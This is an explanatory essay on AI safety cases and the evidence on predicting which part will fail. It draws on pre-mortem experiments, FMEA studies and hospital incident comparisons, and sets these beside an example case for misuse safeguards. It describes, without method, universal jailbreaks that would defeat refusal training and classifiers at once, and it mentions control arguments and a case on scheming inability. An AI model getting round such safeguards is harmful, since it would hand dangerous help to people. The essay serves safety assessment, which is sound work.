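# Predicting in advance which part of an AI safety case will fail

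## What a safety case is and what it means for a part to fail

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, with evidence for each step, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore oil platforms for decades, and since 2024 AI companies and governments have been adapting the idea to advanced AI models. Before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, the developer usually writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The argument has many parts and nobody has time to strengthen them all, so a safety team would like to know beforehand which one will fail. It is not obvious that anyone can predict this, but there is some evidence to test it with. Other industries have kept lists of expected failures alongside records of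 actual ones, and AI developers now have some safety cases and incidents of their own.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Good test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they show that the system is safe enough.

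Claims are the statements that make up the argument. The top claim is the conclusion, and the sub-claims are what must hold for it to follow. Evidence can be a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. An assumption is a condition that the writer takes as given. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

### A small example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary company that wants to release an AI assistant. Without filters, the assistant could really help a novice do something terrible. A simplified version of the case has a top claim and three sub-claims.

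| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With its safeguards on, the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold | The three claims below |
| Pathway claim | The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along one route, such as developing a pathogen | Experts' reading of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Filter claim | While the company keeps up its safeguards and procedures, help along that route stays below the threshold | Attacks by hired testers, and a model that turns the results into a yearly risk |
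| Upkeep claim | The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is on offer | The company's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to want to remove the safeguards and be able to |

These three sub-claims stand in series, so if any one is false, the top claim no longer follows. Three safeguards support the filter claim. The company has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, one classifier (a smaller model that sorts text) screens what users send, and another screens the answers. These safeguards stand in parallel, because a dangerous answer reaches the user only if all three fail to stop it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes OpenAI's layers of alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as defence in depth, which is the same idea.

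The parallel arrangement is less safe than it looks because a shared cause can make all its safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues worry most about a universal jailbreak, a recipe that anyone can apply mechanically to any question to get the answer an unfiltered model would have given. Such a recipe defeats the refusal training and both classifiers at once. Other safeguards in the example do not work as layers. Banning an account slows the attacker down, and paying a bounty for reported jailbreaks shortens the time each jailbreak keeps working.

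Time is in fact what the evidence for the filter claim measures. Testers try to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered, and the company records how long they spend evading the safeguards for each one. It then estimates yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after investing time t. The safeguards enter through p. If a novice with the unfiltered assistant would reach a certain chance of success after time t and r requests, then with filters the same chance takes t plus the time needed to evade the filters r times. The company subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all, and compares the difference with its threshold.

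This calculation rests on six assumptions, including that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks, and that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unfiltered assistant, only more slowly. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the six are false, but defend them because a developer can make each one conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk. A part of a safety case can often be wrong in this way without being the part that fails.

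### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators had previously told companies which design rules to follow. With safety cases, they set goals instead and left the operator, who knows the plant best, to show how it met them.

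Safety cases have been used for six decades, but whether they work is still unsettled. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, grant that industries adopt them on face validity and that critics have a point about the lack of robust evidence. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted a known danger, that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The long history is a reason to take the format seriously, but it gives little reason to think that people can find the weak points in the safety cases they write.

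The idea spread quickly in AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out a general framework. The same year AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), began a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that then existed. It acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their policies. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it still called a full safety case an "aspirational north star". Two months later the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth*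 (2026), listed the absence of safety evidence before release as one of ten critical gaps in British AI policy.

Safety engineers have some reservations about how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers mostly write the case once the model exists, whereas in aerospace the case is developed along with the design. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that the final tests are only one step. This matters for hardening, meaning effort spent to make a part less likely to fail, because a team that first learns of a weak part in the week before release has fewer ways to repair it.

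### Three kinds of argument

AI safety cases mostly rest on one of three arguments. In an inability argument, the developer contends that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. In a safeguards argument, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call control, the developer concedes that the model might be capable of the harm and contends that filters, isolation or monitoring prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer contends that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. (They add a fourth for much more powerful systems, deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems.)

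Developers expect to move through these roughly in order. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on inability while a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and on mitigations once it has them. The choice of argument changes how much a given doubt matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks an earlier DeepMind case to rely on control measures. According to the paper, many of the doubts it lists would be fatal to a case based on inability alone, but are less serious for the new version.

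### How a part fails

A claim can be false from the start. The filter claim in the example depends on the hired testers being more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for. If the testers were worse at evading filters than an ordinary visitor to a jailbreak forum, the claim was already false when the company signed the case.

A part can also fail because its evidence supports only a narrower claim than the one the case makes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes the claim that was measured from the useful claim drawn from it. "Testers attacked for six weeks and found no universal jailbreak" is a measurement. "Novices will not find one" is a useful claim, and inferring it from the measurement needs its own justification. Without that justification, the case fails as an argument even if the useful claim is true, because it gives nobody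 good reason to believe it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a premise of this sort, which the outside reviewers judged to be closer to an intuitive analogy than to evidence.

An assumption in a safety case can be true at first and later become false. The imaginary company allows itself one month to respond to a new jailbreak. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month looked short enough. But that result depends on attacks being slow. If a new tool let a novice finish in days, a month would be far too long, even though the safety case hadn't changed. AI systems are unusually exposed to such changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for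 AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice.

A safeguard may also be missing, or weaker than the case describes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues guard against this with a sub-claim that the safeguards testers faced are, for practical purposes, no stronger than those users face. If the company had switched off the answer classifier for a few large customers to save money, every measurement in the case would still be accurate, but it would describe a different system from the one those customers use. This should be the easiest of these failures to find, because someone can check which safeguards are running.

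A safety case can also fail because of a claim that nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby require the sub-claims, taken together, to entail the claim above them; otherwise the reasoning has a gap. Without the pathway claim, for example, the filter and upkeep claims could both be true while the assistant causes harm by some other route. Bloomfield and Rushby think gaps of this kind cause most of the safety problems in aviation. They attribute all accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none to a failure to build what the requirements specified. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose safety requirements did not deal with a fault in a single sensor. This is two experienced engineers' summary of the record, not a count. AI may well have more of both kinds of failure, since nobody can yet check a trained model against a specification the way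 an aircraft manufacturer checks flight software.

Investigators often cannot tell these failures apart. If a jailbreak found in the fifth month after release already worked on release day, a claim was false from the start. If it depended on a tool that did not exist at release, an assumption stopped holding. The difference matters for prediction because in the first situation there was already a flaw to find at release.

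### Predicting the failure

People have several established methods for finding the weak part in advance. Hazard analysis is the general name for any systematic search, before an accident, for ways a system could cause harm.

- In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why.
- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part or step can fail (its failure modes) and score each failure, usually for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues modelled their framework for AI safety cases on methods of this family.
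- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process to find dangerous deviations. Applied to the example, "more" might lead someone to ask what happens if a novice sends a thousand requests a day.
- A red team consists of people whose task is to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. The hired testers in the example are one.

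Safety case reviewers also search for defeaters, and OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 require a version of this search. According to 卜's Chinese-language news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second staff member must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer.

A prediction from any of these methods can succeed to different degrees. Suppose the answer classifier can miss instructions that a user has split across several messages. The weakness was *listed* if an earlier analysis named it. It was *ranked* if the analysts rated it a priority, above most of the other entries. It was *acted on* if somebody strengthened the classifier against it in time. The hit rate is the share of later failures that an earlier analysis had listed.

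A list of predicted failures can have a high hit rate just because it is long. Suppose that ten failures occur and the list had named eight of them. The hit rate is 80 per cent whether the list had 20 entries or 200. Now suppose that the team could harden only ten entries and, having no ranking, chose them at random. On average, it would have covered four of the eight failures from the list of 20, but only 0.4 from the list of 200. The longer list has the same hit rate but is nearly useless for deciding what to harden.

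Vagueness has a similar effect. "A filter fails" will match almost any incident with the assistant, and a generous judge who already knows what happened will score it as a hit. A table of defeaters can be more informative than a bare list if it records how much each doubt matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has such a table, but cautions that an open defeater is only a sign that a part needs more evidence or argument, not evidence that the case will fail. An entry in such a table counts as listed, and whether it also counts as ranked depends on how serious the writers judged it to be at the time.

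The hit rate can also understate the forecasters' skill. When a team lists a weakness, ranks it high and repairs it, the failure usually never happens, so it isn't counted. The failures that are counted are weighted towards those that people missed, or saw and left alone. Records of near misses and repaired weaknesses partly correct for this, where an organisation kept them.

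## Experiments on how well people foresee failures

Researchers have rarely tested foresight directly, by asking people how a plan will fail and later comparing their answers with what went wrong. Most experiments measure something easier, such as how many reasons for failure people can think of, how confident they are in the plan, or whether two teams think of the same failures. These results help show whether a safety team can find the weakest part of its safety case, though less directly than advocates of failure-prediction methods sometimes suggest.

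### Pre-mortems

*Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 article for managers by the psychologist Klein, contrasts the pre-mortem with ordinary critique, in which a team discusses what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces an imagined failure, and team members separately list reasons for it, including ones they would normally keep back out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded, and the project manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

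In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent team member warned that a military planning program would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise was valuable because it got people to share what they already knew, but that is different from foreseeing a failure that nobody had thought of.

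Klein supported the method with a single experiment. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. According to Collins's review of the evidence, *The premortem*, the first group gave about 30 per cent more reasons for the event. Klein's article presents this as a 30 per cent gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. But Collins points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not show whether the first group was more likely to identify the eventual cause.

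Later trials mostly measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students each used one of five procedures to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Students who imagined that the plan had failed (the pre-mortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

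Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for getting everyone to change their passwords after a possible security breach. The pre-mortem lowered confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem in a group rather than alone made no measurable difference.

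Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence. Neither trial compared the students' ratings with how the plan turned out, so the drop could reflect better judgement or mere pessimism. The rebound that Veinott and colleagues found is also mildly worrying, because a team could leave the exercise reassured by untested fixes.

There is also some evidence that pre-mortems draw people's attention to causes of failure they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued a health goal or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it blamed their imagined failures more on outside factors, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill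 and effort. They also did no more than anyone else to improve their results. A safety team with the same habit would be more likely to write "a foreign government attacks us" than "our tests were too easy", though it can do much more about the tests. Gandhi's participants were individuals with a personal stake in the result, so we don't know whether engineers reviewing a shared system would behave the same way.

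Only one of these trials compared people's reasons with a real failure, and that failure had already happened. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop tested the pre-mortem against brainstorming with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a historical case in which the planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. An expert panel scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the ones the original planners had missed.

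This is the best evidence that pre-mortems help people find the right failure, but it is fairly limited. With teams of that size, 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams, all working on one case. The panel also knew what had happened, so it was open to hindsight bias, which *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that preceded an event. The panel did not know which technique each team had used, so any generosity towards vague entries should have favoured both groups about equally. The comparison between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than either group's score. The study also measured only whether teams had listed the failure, not whether they had ranked it high.

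### What a diagram leaves out

Whereas a pre-mortem starts from a blank page, the reviewer of a safety case usually starts from an argument that somebody else has laid out, often as a diagram. A classic experiment suggests that this makes it harder to notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems".

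The researchers asked people to divide 100 starting failures among the branches. People who saw the full tree put about 8 of them under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. The first group had assigned about 39 failures to those three, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put about 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

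The experiment used the first group's estimates as the standard for comparison, so it shows that the groups were inconsistent but does not measure how accurate any of them were. Some of the gap may also come from relabelling, since someone who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem. Relabelling would still be a problem for a team deciding what to strengthen, because the team would overrate the visible branches and have no entry for the ignition system.

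A diagram of a safety case can lead reviewers to make the same error. Suppose the example case for an AI assistant left out the upkeep claim, that the safeguards stay in place. The remaining pathway and filter claims would look like a complete argument. If the experiment carries over, a reviewer would underestimate the chance that the case fails for a reason not shown, and would direct most of the hardening effort at the two claims on the page. Adding a box marked "other" would probably not fix this, since the fault tree in the experiment had one.

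The neatness of a diagram is therefore weak evidence that it is complete. As a simple precaution, a reviewer can list ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's argument. Comparing that list with the harms the argument covers gives at least some sign of how much each has missed.

### Two teams, one process

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods for predicting failures in a London hospital service where pharmacists monitor patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through a process and ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a version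 of FMEA designed for healthcare (HFMEA). Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same map of the process.

Two of the researchers then compared the lists and decided which entries matched.

| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Matched in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

(The match counts differ because one entry sometimes matched two in the other list.) Even counting partial matches, each group found less than half of what the other listed.

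The groups disagreed at least as much about priorities. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording an incorrect dose. The SWIFT group picked out three risks as especially important. The HFMEA group had listed two of them without rating them high, and had covered the third only through several narrower entries. So if the service had addressed only the top-rated risks, it would have addressed quite different ones depending on which group it had asked. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

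Potts and colleagues changed the method and the people at the same time, so we can't tell from their study which of the two caused the disagreement. The HFMEA group also had three times as much time. They reply that structured methods are supposed to make the result depend less on who takes part. They also cite Shebl and colleagues (2009), who avoided part of the problem by having two groups apply the same method, FMEA, to the same drug process in a hospital. The groups mapped the process in similar ways, but only a small number of risks appeared on both lists, and the groups rated the severity of those differently.

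A more recent study found much more agreement. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) divided 13 pharmacists at a hospital in Colombo into two teams. Each team held five two-hour meetings on how the pharmacy dispenses medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and the paper counts 69 of these 90 entries as common to both. Its merged table has 24 failure modes found by both teams, ten by only Team A and eight by only Team B. These counts are hard to reconcile, but both show far more overlap than in London.

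It is not surprising that the Colombo teams thought of similar failures. All their members were pharmacists in the same department who had attended the same workshop on medication safety five months earlier, and one researcher facilitated every meeting. The teams also had more time than either London group.

The teams still disagreed about which failures mattered most. Each team multiplied its three FMEA scores for a failure mode to get a priority number between 1 and 100. Team A's top failure was counting out the wrong quantity of medicine, which it scored at 40 and Team B scored at 16. Copying the wrong dose onto a label got 36 from Team A and 6 from Team B. One of Team B's three top failures, not noticing an error in the prescription, got 24 from Team B and 12 from Team A. Multiplication exaggerates small differences, since a team that scores each of the three factors one point higher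 can easily double the result. But FMEA teams normally use these numbers to decide what to fix.

Few other studies have tested whether such lists are repeatable. In *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety*, Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies of methods for finding risks in surgery. Only five reported on qualities such as reliability or validity, and none of those five used HFMEA.

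Agreement between teams would not prove foresight, because two teams can agree on the wrong failures. Checking whether the lists were right requires comparing them with real events. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this using a hospital's incident reports.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Two overlapping lists do provide something that one list cannot, which is an estimate of how many failure modes are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry tags. The simplest version, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

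N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, n₁₂ is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one team lists 50 failure modes and another lists 60, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 + 60 − 20 = 90 distinct failure modes. The second team found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the failure modes that exist, the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150, and 60 of those are on neither list.

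The weak step is the assumption that the second team's success on the first team's list is typical of its success in general. Inspection models such as the one in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) treat the finds of two inspectors as independent. Real teams tend to find the same obvious things and miss the same obscure ones, so the first team's list is an unusually easy sample. Let p and q be the average chances that the first and second team list a failure mode, and let c be the covariance of these chances, which is positive when the ones that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. Then

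estimate ≈ true total × pq / (pq + c)

and any positive c makes the estimate too low.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 280 failure modes, 80 obvious and 200 obscure. Each team, working separately, finds half of the obvious ones. The first team finds 5 per cent of the obscure ones and the second finds 10 per cent. On average, the first list has 40 + 10 = 50 entries, the second has 40 + 20 = 60, and they share 20 + 1 = 21. These counts are almost the same as in the earlier example, and the formula gives about 143, roughly half of the true total.

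Neither team can think of failure modes that lie outside the process map or require knowledge that no one on either team has. If there were another 100 of these, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

Potts and colleagues applied a variant of the formula to their two workshops. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated that 190 risks might exist. By the same count, the two groups together had found about 110, which leaves about 80 that neither listed. The estimate of the total depends heavily on how one treats partial matches. It would fall to about 150 if they counted as full matches and rise to nearly 260 if they were ignored.

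The bigger problem is that both groups missed some of the same risks. Earlier investigations of incidents at the service, along with interviews, had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one organisation to another, and that communication with family doctors was a particular problem. Both workshops largely missed this because the map they worked from covered only steps under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned the chance that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one, or hygiene and the safe handling of needles, even though the clinic takes blood samples. Because both groups missed these risks, the overlap between their lists gave no indication of them. The estimate of 190 is therefore best read as a guess at how many risks such workshops could have found with that map.

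The Colombo teams show even more clearly why the formula's estimate needs caution. In their merged table, Team A has 34 failure modes and Team B has 32, with 24 in common. Together the teams found 42, and the formula estimates a total of about 45, which would mean they missed only about three. That estimate might be right, but neither team included a doctor, a nurse or a patient. Two teams of pharmacists who had attended the same workshop would list many of the same failure modes whether or not they had missed something important.

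The estimate can also be too high. If two teams divide the work, or one looks at software while the other looks at procedures, their lists will share few entries even when together they have found nearly everything. Overlap also looks too low when judges fail to recognise the same failure described in different words. Low overlap suggests that each list is incomplete on its own, but it can also mean that the teams think differently and so cover more ground together. For finding the part of a safety case that will fail, I expect a second team with a different background to be more useful than one like the first, even though it makes the estimate harder to trust.

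Software companies use the method too. According to *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), a company can have one team search its code for security flaws, leave the flaws unfixed, and see how many of them a second team finds. The result goes out of date quickly if developers keep changing the code, as they usually do with AI systems. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate. Lists from additional inspectors help analysts check whether the same flaws keep turning up, but they can't reveal a type of flaw that all the inspectors miss.

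Testers who can run a system many times can also estimate the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. The standard method, the Good-Turing estimate, puts this chance at roughly s/n, where n is the number of runs observed and s is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. With 1,000 runs and 30 kinds of failure seen once, the chance is about 3 per cent. In simulations with known bugs, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) found that an estimate of this form was on average equal to the true figure or slightly above it.

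A developer who estimates the chance of a new kind of failure after every test session, and stops when the estimate looks low enough, may have stopped when it was low only by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had helped to identify 538 kinds of failure. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained a failure, so on average each kind appeared in fewer than two. When they drew sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average before the bound fell below 10 per cent.

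This avoids relying on a team's imagination, because the failures come from the system itself. But the bound covers only how often new failures will appear, and a very rare failure may do the most harm. The bound also requires test sessions to resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Ordinary coding requests may meet that condition, but attacks on the filters in the example safety case would not, because an attacker looks for unusual requests and repeats whichever one works.

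## Hazard analyses checked against incident records

Hospitals provide the most direct test of hazard analysis, because some have both an FMEA of a procedure and a database of staff-reported incidents. Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams at English teaching hospitals to carry out FMEAs on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, intravenous antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. The researchers then searched the hospitals' incident database for the three years to January 2009 and found 22 relevant reports. Thirteen of these (59 per cent) described a type of failure that the teams had listed.

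Seven of the nine missed reports were about omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The other two were about drug charts that gave the wrong route for the medicine. The teams seem to have understood the process well, since a researcher who followed staff around the wards for two weeks recorded the same main steps. But the teams apparently did not consider that someone might skip one of those steps.

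Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, made a similar comparison in a radiotherapy department. A team of doctors, physicists and technologists listed 63 failure modes in the planning of stereotactic body radiation therapy, which aims high doses at a small target. Thirteen of the 33 near misses from this process in the department's database were not on the list.

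The team had listed 33 − 13 = 20 of the 33 failures that occurred, a hit rate of 61 per cent, and had missed 39 per cent. The paper gives the share missed as 17 per cent, because it divides the 13 misses by the combined list of 63 + 13 = 76 failure modes. That looks much better than the result for the antibiotics, but a hit rate should count only failures that occurred, and 43 of the 76 are failures that the team predicted and nobody had reported. Padding the list would also lower the share missed. If the team had added 100 far-fetched failure modes that never happened, it would have dropped to 13/176, or 7 per cent, though the team would have foreseen nothing more.

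The figures of 59 and 61 per cent are close partly by luck, because the two studies count different things. Shebl and colleagues counted reports, so omitted doses count seven times. Yang and colleagues counted each event as a separate failure mode. By type, the antibiotic teams missed only two failures. Their 13 matching reports could cover between one and 13 types, which puts their hit rate by type between 33 and 87 per cent. That rate comes closer to measuring how complete the list was, whereas the rate by report measures how many of its incidents a hospital foresaw.

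Neither study strictly tested a forecast, because in both the incidents came before the FMEA. Team members could have remembered them, which should have raised the hit rate. Incident databases are also very incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems picked up only about 6 per cent of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. Failures that staff do not notice are probably also harder for an FMEA team to think of, so the true hit rate may well be below 60 per cent.

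### Starting with the list

Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, avoided the problem of memory by listing failure modes before staff reported the incidents. Their department in Erlangen, Germany, had identified 23 failure modes in its standard radiotherapy. From September 2022, staff could report incidents at terminals with a button for each of these failure modes and another for anything else. In 15 months they submitted 304 reports. Of these, 133 were relevant to the FMEA, and 91 of those (68 per cent) matched a listed failure mode. A safety officer worked backwards from the other 42 to the failures that might have contributed to them. After a mixed team reviewed the results, the department added 16 failure modes to its list.

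The figure of 68 per cent overstates how well the original list anticipated failures. A single failure mode, a missing or wrong outline of an organ that the radiation could damage, accounted for 68 of the 91 matching reports. Of the remaining 65 reports, only 23 (35 per cent) matched. Eleven of the listed failure modes turned up in reports, along with 16 new ones, so the original list had contained roughly 41 per cent of the types reported. The buttons may also have made staff more likely to report failures already on the list.

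The original list had covered five of the six adverse events, meaning those that affected a patient's care. It had covered only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses, and 14 of those 17 involved the missing outline. (Kornek and colleagues compare this with the earlier American result, but quote it the wrong way round. The 13 near misses in that study were the ones the FMEA team had missed.)

In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) examine the lung radiotherapy service of a British cancer centre. Its team listed 36 failure modes, which covered 25 of 38 incidents that staff reported over two years.

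| Study | Failure modes listed | Relevant incidents | Incidents of a listed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | not stated | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 (68%) |

The longest list in the table did not have the highest hit rate, probably because teams group failures differently. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted "planner produces undeliverable plan" as one failure mode, although it could have many causes, so it could match many incidents.

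The incidents the British team missed resemble the omitted doses. Of the 13, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were scheduled images that staff failed to take, and one was a change of treatment that nobody told the patient about. The remaining one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their discussions concentrated on wrong actions and neglected late or missing ones, perhaps because a delay is hard to score for severity. They suggest asking, for every step on the process map, what ensures that the step happens. This question takes little effort to ask, and it also applies to AI. A reviewer of the example safety case would readily list ways in which the answer classifier could misjudge an answer, but could easily forget to ask what happens if an answer never reaches it.

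Missed failures matter less if they are minor, but the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 events their team had missed all fell in the lower half of the ranking and were significantly less severe than the listed failures. But an earlier abstract of the same study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), puts the 13 in the middle half and adds that the incident system had rated three of them severe or critical. Gilmore and Rowbottom's misses were mostly minor. Kornek and colleagues, who scored each failure by its worst plausible outcome and set aside trivial reports, found no difference in priority between their 16 additions and the original 23. How serious the missed failures appear seems to depend partly on whether one judges a near miss by the harm it did or by the harm it could have done.

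### Why the rankings did worse than the lists

An FMEA priority number is usually the product of three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability (where a high score means hard to detect). Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the probability scores and how often staff reported the failures. The FMEA teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days was listed as "rare" in the incident database.

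This comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams. Under-reporting makes every failure look rarer than it is. The comparison also sets the harm a failure could do, which the teams scored, against the harm that reporters saw. The teams gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7, while the reported incidents had done little or no harm. Correlations between the teams' scores and the database's ratings were 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. Neither was statistically significant, but with so few failures to compare, this is only weak evidence that the scores were uninformative.

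The arithmetic is a more basic problem. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. Multiplying them treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, which nobody has established. Shebl and colleagues give an example with two failure modes.

| Severity | Probability | Detectability | Priority number | Priority number if severity rises by one |
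|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

A frequent, mild failure and a rare, grave one get the same priority score. If the team raises both severity ratings by one point, the mild failure's score rises by 64 and the grave one's by only 24. The original tie depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Severity ratings only mark an order, so whoever wrote the scale could have called the graver harm 9 instead of 8 without changing what it meant, and the grave failure would have scored higher. The possible priority scores are also unevenly spaced. According to Bowles, whom Shebl and colleagues cite, only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000 can occur, and the second highest is 900.

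Multiplying factors makes sense when they are quantities for which "twice as much" has a definite meaning. The formula for yearly risk in the example safety case multiplies such quantities, including attempts per year and expected damage. A team that wants to rank failure modes by multiplying factors needs estimates of that kind, even if they are rough.

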